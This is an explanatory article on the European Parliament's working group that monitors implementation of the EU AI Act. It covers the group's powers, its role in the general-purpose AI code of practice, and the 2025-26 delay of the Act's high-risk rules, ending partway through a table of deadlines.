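# The European Parliament's working group on the implementation of the AI Act

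## Why Parliament set up the group in 2024, and what it can do

The Joint Working Group on the Implementation and Enforcement of the Artificial Intelligence Act consists of members of the European Parliament who monitor how the EU's main law on artificial intelligence works in practice. Parliament's Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and its Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) set it up in 2024. Its co-chairs are Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, for IMCO, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal group Renew Europe, for LIBE. Much of the group's work concerns the European Commission, the EU's executive, which has to turn the law's general duties into detailed guidance and also enforces part of the law itself. The group's members question officials and outsiders, usually in private, and a co-chair then reports to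 the committees in public.

### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for Parliament's research service, distinguishes four levels of risk. Practices that pose an "unacceptable" risk, such as scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, are illegal. High-risk systems, which are used where errors can seriously harm people, as in hiring or policing, may be sold only if they meet a set of requirements. Where AI could deceive people, companies must disclose its use, for instance by labelling deepfakes. The Act adds very few requirements for all other systems.

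Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. All providers of general-purpose models have some transparency duties. Providers of the most capable or most widely used models must also evaluate them and assess "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act sets out these duties in general terms and leaves the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply.

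Under the original timetable, the bans applied from February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most other rules, including the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, were to apply from August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, were to apply from August 2027. Parliament and the member states' governments later changed some of these dates.

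National authorities enforce the rules for AI systems. In each country, a notifying authority selects the bodies that assess high-risk systems before they reach the market. A market surveillance authority checks systems afterwards and can request documents and impose fines. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, but Marcelin notes that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 states.

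This division gave the Commission an unusual amount to do. Its AI Office would write guidelines, organise the drafting of the code and then supervise the companies the code applied to. Parliament had negotiated the law for almost three years, but it has traditionally had little say in how laws are implemented.

### Complaints about the AI Office

Members were unhappy with the Commission's preparations before the AI Act was in force. In March 2024 the Commission was already hiring technical and policy staff for the AI Office, but it would not look for a director until the Act had final approval (Kroet, *Commission to look for head of AI Office*, Euronews, 2024). Three members from different political groups asked the Commission how it would choose the director, and said they wanted "an international expert in the field" with a deep understanding of the technology (Van Sparrentak, Hahn and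 Voss, *Selection procedure for and profile of the director*, 2024). The Commission chose one of its own officials, Lucilla Sioli, who had been its director for AI and digital industry (*Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office*, Agence Europe, 2024).

The dispute over the code of practice was more serious. In July 2024 a group of members, including Benifei, wrote to the Commission about its plan to involve only the providers of general-purpose models at first. A report by the Italian news agency ANSA, *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024), quotes their warning that providers could then "define concrete practices on their own terms". They asked the Commission to include civil society, academics and other businesses. Their concern is understandable, because if following the code is the simplest way to show compliance with the Act, the people who draft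 it largely decide what compliance means.

Within weeks, the AI Office had opened the process. The European Commission (2024) invited civil society organisations, rightsholders, academics and companies that build on other firms' models to apply by 25 August to take part in the drafting. ANSA (2024) mentioned the members' letter in its report on the change but did not say that the letter had caused it. The timing makes it plausible that the letter had some influence.

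### From the July decision to the first meeting

On 26 July, between the letter and the end of that summer's consultation, Bertuzzi (2024) reported the plan for a working group in *EU lawmakers approve working group to monitor AI law's implementation*, written for the regulatory news service MLex. Parliament would follow the example of its groups on the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms' handling of illegal content and other risks, and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the market power of the largest platforms. Those groups existed, he wrote, to "maintain political pressure on the European Commission". The CADE Project's *European Parliament forms joint working group to monitor AI Act implementation* reports that the two committees were worried about the transparency of the AI Office's staffing and the role of civil society, which members had been complaining about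 since the spring. How the group would function was to be decided after the summer break.

The older groups offered a template. They were made up of the rapporteurs from the committees involved, and the lead rapporteurs chaired them. A rapporteur drafts Parliament's position on a bill and leads its negotiations. According to Kroet's *European Parliament's legal committee seeks involvement in AI group*, the groups followed the Commission's work on each law and invited officials and companies to discuss it. This arrangement keeps the people who know what a compromise was supposed to mean involved when the Commission interprets it. It also gives them a continuing role in the law they wrote, which may be one reason other committees wanted to take part. The Legal Affairs Committee (JURI) asked to join that autumn. Committees had already fought over the AI Act in 2021, when the Commission proposed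 it, and had ended with IMCO and LIBE leading jointly.

On 14 October the working group was approved by the LIBE coordinators, the members picked by each political group, one per committee, to prepare the committee's decisions. Benifei was the obvious choice for co-chair from IMCO. For LIBE, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *European Parliament's civil liberty committee clears AI working group* that the favourite was Sophie Wilmès, a former Belgian prime minister. Two days later the post went to McNamara, whom Renew Europe had chosen at an internal meeting, according to Bertuzzi (2024) in *Michael McNamara appointed co-chair of European Parliament's AI working group*. The result preserved the political balance of the original negotiations, which Benifei had led with Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian member of Renew.

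Benifei had spent the previous term negotiating the Act, while McNamara, a barrister and farmer, entered the European Parliament only in July 2024. McNamara had represented Clare in the Irish parliament from 2011 to 2016 and from 2020 to 2024. *Michael McNamara*, a profile by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, records that he chaired the Irish parliament's special committee on the response to COVID-19 and later a committee on drug use, so he had run parliamentary scrutiny before, though not of AI. In January 2026 he also became LIBE's rapporteur on the bill to simplify the Act, a separate role from his work in the group.

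The group first met on 24 October 2024 in Strasbourg. McNamara reported on the meeting to LIBE on 21 November and took questions from its members. According to the European Parliament's *Working Group* page, the group met again in Brussels on 4 December, and another meeting was planned for a week later.

### Who sits in the group and how it works

According to *Échange interparlementaire* (Keuten, 2026), a report for the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, LIBE chair Javier Zarzalejos told visiting national lawmakers in April 2026 that the group included members of IMCO and LIBE, some of whom had negotiated the Act. He said it also had members from the committees for legal affairs, for industry, research and energy, and for culture and education. Besides the co-chairs, the membership list on Parliament's page for the group includes Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat, Markéta Gregorová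 of the Czech Pirate Party, and Kim Van Sparrentak of the Greens, one of the three who had questioned the Commission about the AI Office's director.

The group meets about once a month. McNamara told the same audience that it had heard from the AI Office, the drafters of two codes of practice, data protection authorities, standards bodies, industry, civil society and consumer representatives. The meeting of 4 February 2026, for example, had two panels. In one, the experts drafting a code on the labelling of AI-generated content presented their progress. In the other, Sioli explained the Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act, and members questioned her about it.

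A month later, the group heard from Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, whose office polices the EU institutions' use of AI. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, Wiewiórowski (2026) told members that his staff had asked the institutions to look for prohibited AI practices and that the institutions had reported none. The institutions were assessing themselves, so this is weak evidence that there were none. He also said that a voluntary survey had found potentially high-risk uses concentrated in employment and in security and justice, so members could direct their next questions there.

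The group also gets information from national lawmakers, since much of the Act is enforced in their countries. It met them in private in December 2025, and again on 15 April 2026 to discuss regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under supervision before selling them. Benifei asked how closely national parliaments had examined their governments' choice of authorities, and whether those authorities had enough money and independence. An Italian deputy admitted that parliamentarians could not always easily see how far their own country had got. A Portuguese member said that his country had given the job to its telecoms regulator, which did not yet have the expertise.

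Most of the group's meetings are closed, but a co-chair reports publicly to a committee afterwards. The European Parliament lists eight recordings of these reports for 2025. They cover the group's work regularly, but only as a co-chair presents it, so an outsider can seldom tell whether the whole group supported a criticism or only the person presenting it.

### What the group can and cannot do

Parliament's Rules of Procedure (European Parliament, 2025) have separate rules for standing committees, special committees, committees of inquiry and subcommittees, but none for working groups of this kind. The AI group is based on an agreement between the coordinators of the IMCO and LIBE committees. When it needs formal powers, it has to go through one of those committees or the plenary, the full assembly of members.

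| | Working group | IMCO or LIBE | Plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear witnesses | By invitation | By invitation, with some pressure on those who refuse | Can set up a committee of inquiry |
| Obtain documents | By asking | By asking, with the same pressure | Through a committee of inquiry |
| Adopt a formal position | No | Votes on reports and draft resolutions | Votes on resolutions and laws |
| Block a Commission act | No | Can propose an objection | Can veto delegated acts only |

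Even a full committee cannot summon people in the ordinary sense. Under Rule 222, it may invite the Commission or anyone else to speak (European Parliament, 2025). Rule 127, new in July 2024, adds that people are "expected" to attend and to supply relevant documents. If they refuse, the committee can turn to Parliament's President, who may have their long-term access badges withdrawn, issue a statement of dissatisfaction, or ask the institution or organisation concerned to explain itself to the leaders of the political groups. Losing a badge is a nuisance for a lobbyist but matters little to a company with no office in Brussels. As Mańko (2024) sets out in *The European Parliament's new Rules of Procedure*, the rule covers committee meetings and special hearings. It does not mention working groups, so a company that declined the AI group's invitation would seem to risk nothing under it unless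 IMCO or LIBE repeated the invitation in its own name.

Committees of inquiry have broader powers. They can request documents and expert reports, send missions to member states, hear officials and invite witnesses to testify under oath, though witnesses may decline to take the oath. Since 2024 Parliament can also call commissioners to a "special scrutiny hearing" at short notice. A committee may propose a hearing, but the Conference of Presidents, which includes the leaders of the political groups, decides whether to hold it.

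Whether Parliament can block a Commission measure depends on the measure's legal form. The Commission can change some parts of the AI Act, such as the list of high-risk uses, by delegated act, which takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council, where the member states' governments sit, objects within a set period. An objection from Parliament needs a majority of all its members. Parliament has less power over an implementing act, which settles how to apply a law uniformly. It can only declare, by resolution, that the Commission has exceeded its powers. The Commission must then review the draft, but it may keep it. After the group's first meeting, the French newsletter Electron Libre asked how far Parliament meant to influence the implementing acts then in preparation, which it could argue about but not block.

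Even these procedures do not apply to guidelines, and Parliament has no vote on the text of the code of practice. Guidelines and the code were the main things the Commission had to produce in the group's first year, so the group began work where Parliament's formal powers were weakest. It did have access to the officials and drafters while they were still writing, and it could make disagreements public.

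### One cycle, from closed meeting to public statement

The group discussed the first draft of the code of practice in December 2024, and on 12 December Benifei told IMCO that some measures needed clarifying and strengthening. *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*, Stieffatre's report for the Brussels news service Agence Europe, attributed several demands to the group as a whole, including a role for independent experts in assessing systemic risks. The group could not put those demands to a binding vote. Benifei returned to the committee in February 2025 with "serious concerns" about the second draft.

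After the third draft, seven members wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, to object that the assessment of some risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary. The letter was not from the working group. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* identifies all seven as rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs (members who negotiate for the other political groups) on the original Act. McNamara was neither, since he arrived after the negotiations had ended. When the final code appeared in July 2025, the public reaction came from him and Benifei, who welcomed it as a compromise and said they were worried about how it would be put into effect.

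Members can also put written questions to the Commission, and they don't need a working group to do so. In June 2026 Benifei, a co-chair of the group, and 40 other members asked the Commission to publish the conflict-of-interest assessment for Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, whom it had just appointed to advise it on the use of AI in industry. Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026) describes Benifei as leading the question.

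## The guidelines and the code of practice for general-purpose AI, November 2024 to August 2025

### How the experts wrote the code, and why companies sign it

Work on the code of practice had already begun when the working group first met in October 2024. The AI Office organised the process, but 13 independent experts wrote the text. They led four drafting groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) reports 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The experts also held workshops for the companies that develop the models, and met representatives of the member states and of Parliament. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) puts the number of contributors at more than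 1,000.

The first draft came out in mid-November 2024, the second in December and the third on 11 March 2025. The Commission missed the Act's 2 May deadline for the final version, amid criticism from several sides and what Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* calls "an intense lobbying campaign by the digital giants". The final text appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect.

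The code has three chapters. Under the transparency chapter, a company documents its model on a standard form, gives some of the information to businesses that build on the model, and keeps the rest ready in case the AI Office requests it. The copyright chapter commits companies to a policy for complying with EU copyright law. They must not get around paywalls, for instance, and their web crawlers must avoid known piracy sites. These two chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models.

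The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a cycle in which the company identifies a model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The company has to complete the cycle before it puts the model on the market, and report to the AI Office on what it did. It must also report serious incidents, within two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The experts assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to do all this, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the chapter published online by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks.

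Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the Commission will mainly check whether signatories keep to the code. Other companies must prove compliance in another way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The AI Office also promised some leniency to early signatories that could not implement everything at once. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, and a company may withdraw its signature at any time. The code's wording also matters to companies that refuse to sign, since they may still have to explain how their measures differ from it.

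### The first two drafts and the guidelines on prohibited practices

In December 2024, the working group asked for a role for independent experts and a clearer method for systemic risk. Stieffatre reported that Benifei also called for stronger rules on mandatory information-sharing, so that models could be checked for bias and compliance with data protection law.

The second draft was due only a week later. It provided for external assessment, as the group had asked, though many commenters found the details too thin. This is poor evidence of the group's influence, because the experts had hundreds of other submissions on the first draft and must have written most of the second by the time Benifei spoke.

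In January Benifei turned to the Commission's guidelines, which are separate from the code and explain how the Commission interprets the Act. Two sets were urgent because the bans applied from 2 February: one on prohibited practices and one on what counts as an "AI system". As of 27 January, the Commission had published neither. Benifei told IMCO that the drafting was "not transparent", that nobody outside could see the latest version, and that the Commission was paying too little attention to warnings about harm to individuals. Stieffatre reports in *European Parliament's monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources* that the group had also criticised the delay and planned two February meetings on the prohibited practices.

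The delay was short, and by March the experts drafting the code could cite the guidelines on prohibited practices in their definition of harmful manipulation. Still, companies had little or no time to study the Commission's interpretation of the bans before they had to obey them. The code compares well on the secrecy Benifei complained about, since its drafters published each draft and, in the third, explained many of the changes.

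According to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*, he raised concerns with IMCO on 17 February about the code's second draft, namely the transparency of training data and whether "downstream suppliers", the businesses that build on someone else's model, could get access to it. A firm that sells a hiring tool has to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but if it did not train the underlying model, it depends on the developer to learn what went into that model.

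### The March letter to Virkkunen

The third draft drew the most detailed objection, the letter to Virkkunen in late March. Eight people who had negotiated the AI Act signed it. Seven had negotiated for Parliament, and two of them, Deirdre Clune and Petar Vitanov, were no longer members. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had represented the member states' governments during Spain's presidency of the Council. Benifei was listed first, as the Act's rapporteur rather than as co-chair of the working group.

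The argument was about which risks companies must assess. In *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, a Fortune article, Meyer (2025) traces how these risks changed across drafts of the code. The first draft counted large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk, and the first two drafts counted large-scale discrimination as one. The third draft required companies to assess only four risks in every case: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It moved discrimination and threats to democratic processes to a separate list "for potential consideration".

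The negotiators objected that assessing such risks had become "entirely voluntary", which they had never intended. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, and one of its recitals (the explanatory clauses at the start of an EU law) mentions discrimination and democratic processes. The negotiators also cited judgments of the EU's Court of Justice that only the legislature may decide a law's essential rules. If that is right, a voluntary code cannot narrow what Parliament and the Council agreed.

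They also accused the experts of confusing whether a model falls under the rules on systemic risk with what its provider must then assess. A model is covered if its capabilities are high enough, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, or if the Commission so decides, taking account of its size and reach. The negotiators held that the provider of a covered model must assess any systemic risk it may pose, by analogy with the Digital Services Act. The experts had instead applied the capability test to the assessment too, so a company had to assess risks outside the list of four only if they were "specific to" the model's high-impact capabilities. Discrimination could easily fail that test, because a model does not need to be very capable to discriminate.

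But the experts' test had a basis in the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The negotiators left those words out when they quoted the definition. "Entirely voluntary" was also a little strong, because the draft required a company to assess other risks if it could reasonably foresee them and they passed the test. Still, the experts had described these as risks that providers "may choose to assess", so the negotiators' reading was understandable. The negotiators' case seems stronger on the list of risks, where the recital is explicit, than on the capability test.

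Oliver and colleagues wrote that some of the risks they had dropped from the list were serious, but that other parts of the AI Act or other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, dealt with them better. Benifei suspected that the list had also been shortened for political reasons. He told Meyer that he thought there was pressure from the United States, and that it would be "very naive" to expect a weaker code to satisfy the Trump administration.

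A Commission spokesperson told Meyer that the Commission would answer the letter in due course and was reserving its position until the final draft. Marietje Schaake, one of the experts and a former member of Parliament, noted the letter's suggestions for better wording and said that the drafters looked forward to further discussion. Benifei and other former negotiators had by then met the AI Office's staff, and Benifei thought afterwards that there was "space for improvement".

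### The July questions and the co-chairs' statement

On 9 July, the day before the code came out, members from several political groups put written questions to the Commission. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*, quotes their complaint about the "last-minute removal of key areas", including public transparency, and about weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Benifei, McNamara, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim Van Sparrentak among the members. They asked how the Commission could reconcile these changes with due process when Parliament had not been consulted, while "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft".

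Public transparency meant publishing the documents in which a company explains how it manages systemic risks and what it found when it assessed a particular model. The second draft required companies to publish these documents with sensitive parts blacked out. In the third, the experts required publication only where it was necessary for assessing and mitigating risk, which they thought was closer to the Act. The final code keeps this condition but lets companies publish summaries instead, and they don't have to publish one for a model that is no riskier than an existing safe model.

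The text published on 10 July weakened the duty but kept it, so "removal" is not quite accurate. The members may have been reacting to an earlier version. The European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* records that writers and human rights groups also appealed to Virkkunen, after a Commission presentation had suggested that public transparency would be dropped altogether. The members may also have seen little difference between a duty with so many exceptions and no duty at all.

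On 16 July, a week after the questions, the co-chairs issued a statement welcoming the finished code. MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025) quotes them calling it a "compromise that retains core protections". According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025), they acknowledged that the drafters had worked under pressure from lobbyists and geopolitics, and called on every provider to sign the code and apply it in full. There is no sign that the whole group voted on the statement, although CADE's headline attributes the welcome to the group.

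The questions and the statement are compatible in substance. People who call a text a compromise admit it has faults, and Benifei had already described the code this way when it appeared. He told Andrews that negotiators had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, while providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse for ignoring the result. The co-chairs also had a practical reason to change their tone. By 16 July the text was final and companies were deciding whether to sign, so further attacks from the Act's supporters would have made it easier for them to refuse.

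The complaint about procedure is harder to reconcile with the welcome. If providers had seen a text that was kept from Parliament, that was as objectionable on 16 July as on 9 July, yet CADE's summary of the statement does not mention it. When the code came out, Voss wrote on LinkedIn that the other members still thought it narrowed the Act's scope and created legal uncertainty.

### Industry's complaint, and who signed

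Industry groups thought the code was too demanding. CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, argued in *AI Act* (2025) that the code imposed a "disproportionate burden" and went beyond the Act. It objected to external evaluations, which the working group had asked for in December. It said the copyright chapter had got worse during drafting, with new rules on handling complaints and on search engines. It also pointed out that the Commission had still not published its guidelines on the rules for general-purpose models, which were supposed to accompany the code. The Commission issued guidance for providers about a week later.

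Meta refused to sign the code. In Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025), Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, blamed "legal uncertainties" and measures that went far beyond the Act. Voss had also complained of legal uncertainty, but he thought the code covered too little of the Act. These opposing criticisms suggest that the Act's definition of systemic risk leaves room for very different readings, though they don't prove that the experts found the right balance.

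Most of the large Western developers still signed the code. Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories on 1 August, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. TechInformed noted that no Chinese companies were on the list. The more recent list on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is shorter. It has 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, plus xAI for the safety and security chapter.

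### Which demands the experts met

| Demand | Who made it | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer method for systemic risk | Working group, December 2024 | Four fixed risks, plus others that pass a test | Step-by-step process, plus four fixed risks | Largely met |
| Independent expert assessment | Working group, December 2024 | Before release, with exceptions | Before release, with exceptions | Partly met |
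| Information for checking bias and data protection | Benifei for the group, December 2024 | AI Office can request documentation | AI Office can request documentation | Partly met |
| Training-data transparency and access for businesses building on models | Benifei, February 2025 | They get the parts of the form meant for them | They get "relevant information" | Partly met |
| Mandatory assessment of risks to rights and democracy | Act's negotiators, March 2025 | "For potential consideration" | Companies must consider them, then decide which are systemic | Partly met |
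| No cuts to public transparency | Members including both co-chairs, July 2025 | Publication where necessary | Summaries where necessary | Mostly refused |
| Consulting Parliament on the final text | The same members, July 2025 | Meetings with Parliament's representatives during drafting | No consultation on late changes, according to the members | Refused |

The biggest change after March was in how companies identify systemic risks. They now have to start from five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the examples include harm to democratic processes. The experts also expanded the possible sources of risk to include capabilities that could seriously and persistently infringe fundamental rights. Each company then works out which risks its model poses and which of those are systemic.

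The negotiators did not win the argument about the capability test, however. Under the final code, a risk still counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. A company could therefore put discrimination on its starting list, conclude that less capable models discriminate too, and assess it no further. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that only the four fixed risks are certain to get a full assessment. These are the same four as in March, although the experts added to their description of harmful manipulation that it could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights.

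This change offers the best case for parliamentary influence. The negotiators objected to a specific passage and discussed it with the AI Office, one of the drafters responded in public, and the passage then moved closer to what the negotiators wanted. But WITNESS, a human rights organisation, had also warned in its *EU AI Act* (2025) that the third draft undermined fundamental rights, and the experts have not said whose objections persuaded them. It is reasonable to think that the letter helped. If it did, the credit belongs to the Act's negotiators, one of whom co-chaired the working group, and not to the group itself.

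The experts kept the principle of independent assessment despite industry's objections, but allowed two exceptions. A company can skip the external evaluation if its model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. It can also go ahead without one if it has searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The working group's support may have helped to keep the requirement in, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

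The group got less of what it wanted on information sharing. Developers give information to businesses that build on their models, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out, but the AI Office has to request it. National authorities can get the documentation only through the AI Office, and only when they strictly need it for their work. This falls short of the mandatory sharing Benifei had called for in December. The public gets a summary of the content used to train each model, but the Act had already required that.

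In the last step, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states are represented, confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Parliament had no part in this step either.

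## Delaying and simplifying the Act, 2025 to mid-2026

### Why the timetable slipped

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, and companies were supposed to have technical standards to follow by then. The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate and robust, for instance, but leaves European standards bodies to specify what that means. If a company follows an official standard, the authorities presume that it complies. Without one, the maker of a hiring tool has to decide for itself what counts as accurate, and the regulator may disagree.

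The standards were late, and member states had missed their own deadline for setting up national authorities. The second delay also affected companies directly, because some high-risk systems need approval from assessors whom those authorities must first appoint. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union law that eventually changed the dates, gives these two delays as its main reasons.

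There was also political pressure. In February 2025 the Commission had promised to cut the regulatory burden on business. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) links this promise to Mario Draghi's report on Europe's economy, which warned that too much regulation could make EU companies less competitive. But more than 133 civil society organisations and experts urged the Commission not to reopen the AI Act.

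McNamara was open to a delay before the Commission proposed one. "I think a delay is acceptable," he told a conference in 2025, though he warned that a long one could deprive the law of "the momentum it needs to work". Duball reports in *Irish MEP McNamara tapped AI Omnibus rapporteur* that the Commission was then considering a pause in the rules for general-purpose models because the code of practice was late. McNamara was therefore not endorsing the later postponement of the high-risk rules, although his warning about a long delay applies to it too.

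Benifei mainly wanted the rules to be the same across Europe. In April 2026 he told national lawmakers that the omnibus would considerably strengthen the AI Office and so further the Act's aim of avoiding fragmented enforcement. He also regretted that the Commission had withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI, since countries might now write conflicting rules. Keuten's account of the meeting does not mention any opinion from Benifei on the delay itself.

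### What the Commission proposed in November 2025

The Commission published the AI omnibus on 19 November 2025. The omnibus would delay the high-risk rules until six months after the Commission decided that the standards and guidance were ready, according to PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*. If that decision never came, the rules would still apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

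This would have let the rules start early if the standards were ready early. But companies might have had only six months' notice, and the Commission, whose own guidance was late, would have controlled the starting date.

The proposal also covered staff training, registration and sensitive data. Companies already had to make sure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough, a duty the Act calls "AI literacy". The Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage companies to train their staff. It also wanted to abolish a registration requirement for companies that decide their system is not high-risk even though it is used in a high-risk area, and to let more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias.

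### The working group's meeting with Lucilla Sioli

A co-chair of the working group reported to committee on 3 December, two weeks after the proposal. Sioli held a session with the group on the omnibus on 4 February 2026. The next day, *Leading EU lawmakers push for fixed AI Act deadlines* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described the first draft of Parliament's changes, by McNamara and Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). They must have written most of it before Sioli spoke, but her answers could still have helped them in the negotiations that followed.

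The meeting's other panel discussed the labelling code, which covers the disclosure of deepfakes and the Act's requirement that companies mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. The omnibus proposed giving existing systems more time to add these marks, so on the same day members could question both the people responsible for the method and the person defending the new deadline.

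The Commission published the code's second draft on 5 March. Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers* presents the draft as a relaxation. The European Parliament's page for the group mentions an exchange of views with the drafters but not what members asked for, so it is unclear whether any members wanted the obligations eased.

### How ready the member states were

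The group's two meetings with national lawmakers, on 8 December 2025 and 15 April 2026, were about the other cause of the delay. In April Benifei reminded them that only eight countries had named their contact points by March, seven months after the deadline.

The countries with plans had chosen very different models. Lithuania and Germany had opted for one central authority, while Spain and Ireland were dividing the work among sector regulators, with one body coordinating them. Poland proposed a new authority, with a head elected by its parliament. Austria and Croatia had not named an authority. Benifei worried that uneven funding and fragmented enforcement would cause trouble, as they had under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. McNamara made the same comparison.

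Progress on regulatory sandboxes was just as uneven. A Lithuanian member said any company there could get a risk analysis, training and advice, and selected companies also got legal help while testing their systems in real conditions. Latvia had set up a national AI centre that could temporarily exempt companies from some legal requirements. Keuten, who wrote the report and also represented Belgium, thought sandboxes were still mostly a buzzword and that Belgian politicians had promised little more than to study them. An Italian deputy said his country was behind Lithuania. These accounts come from a handful of parliaments, and countries that had made progress had more reason to speak.

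Van Sparrentak asked whether countries were using their right to set up joint sandboxes. Keuten's report names no country that was. The Portuguese member liked the idea because it would pool scarce expertise. He said few institutions taught AI policy, yet all 27 countries now needed people who understood a very complicated law, and even the AI Office had struggled to recruit. Benifei agreed, saying that public authorities were competing with private companies that could offer very attractive conditions, and needed recruitment rules that would attract more than just people with a strong sense of duty.

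A delay may not be enough, given the shortage of expertise. Standards bodies can finish their work in an extra year, but a regulator without specialists will still lack them unless its government pays for some.

The Council wanted to move the deadline for national sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. McNamara asked how far countries had got and whether the Act's provisions were workable. The final law set the deadline at 2 August 2027.

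### From the rapporteurs' draft to the final law

Kokalari was the rapporteur for IMCO and McNamara for LIBE. According to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026), she was also a member of the working group. In their draft, she and McNamara replaced the Commission's conditional timetable with fixed dates, restored a literacy duty for companies, narrowed the permission to process sensitive data, and called for adequate resources for the AI Office.

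The fixed dates had wide support. Ireland asked for them in comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected in February, and the Council included them in its own position. The sporting goods federation FESI had sent the rapporteurs its proposed amendments. In an update on the European Outdoor Group's *Projects & Resources* page, FESI said that the draft reflected its call for legal certainty, although it had wanted a single date for all high-risk systems. But Parliament chose the latest dates that the Commission's proposal allowed, which gave companies certainty but removed the public's chance of having the rules apply sooner.

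The two committees adopted the text on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The plenary followed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

The trilogue was harder, and talks collapsed in late April over machinery and medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The EPP, with German support, wanted these products to follow their own safety laws instead of the AI Act. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, had called EU rules a "corset" on industrial AI. The centre-left and several governments objected, as did Merz's coalition partners, the Social Democrats, who warned of gaps in protection.

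Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May that moved only machinery out of the AI Act's main system. The Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. Medical devices stay under the Act. However, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where a product's own safety law already protects people at least as well as the Act does, and can then limit the Act's requirements. It must do this by delegated act, so Parliament will have a veto.

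Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Abstentions had risen since March, at least partly because of dissatisfaction on the right. *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that the conservative ECR group said it would abstain because the law did too little to simplify the rules. Even Renew Europe, McNamara's own group, thought the simplification did not go far enough. The Greens and The Left complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act at all.

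The Council approved the text on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

| Duty | Original date | Commission proposal | Parliament's position, March 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Six months after a Commission decision, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
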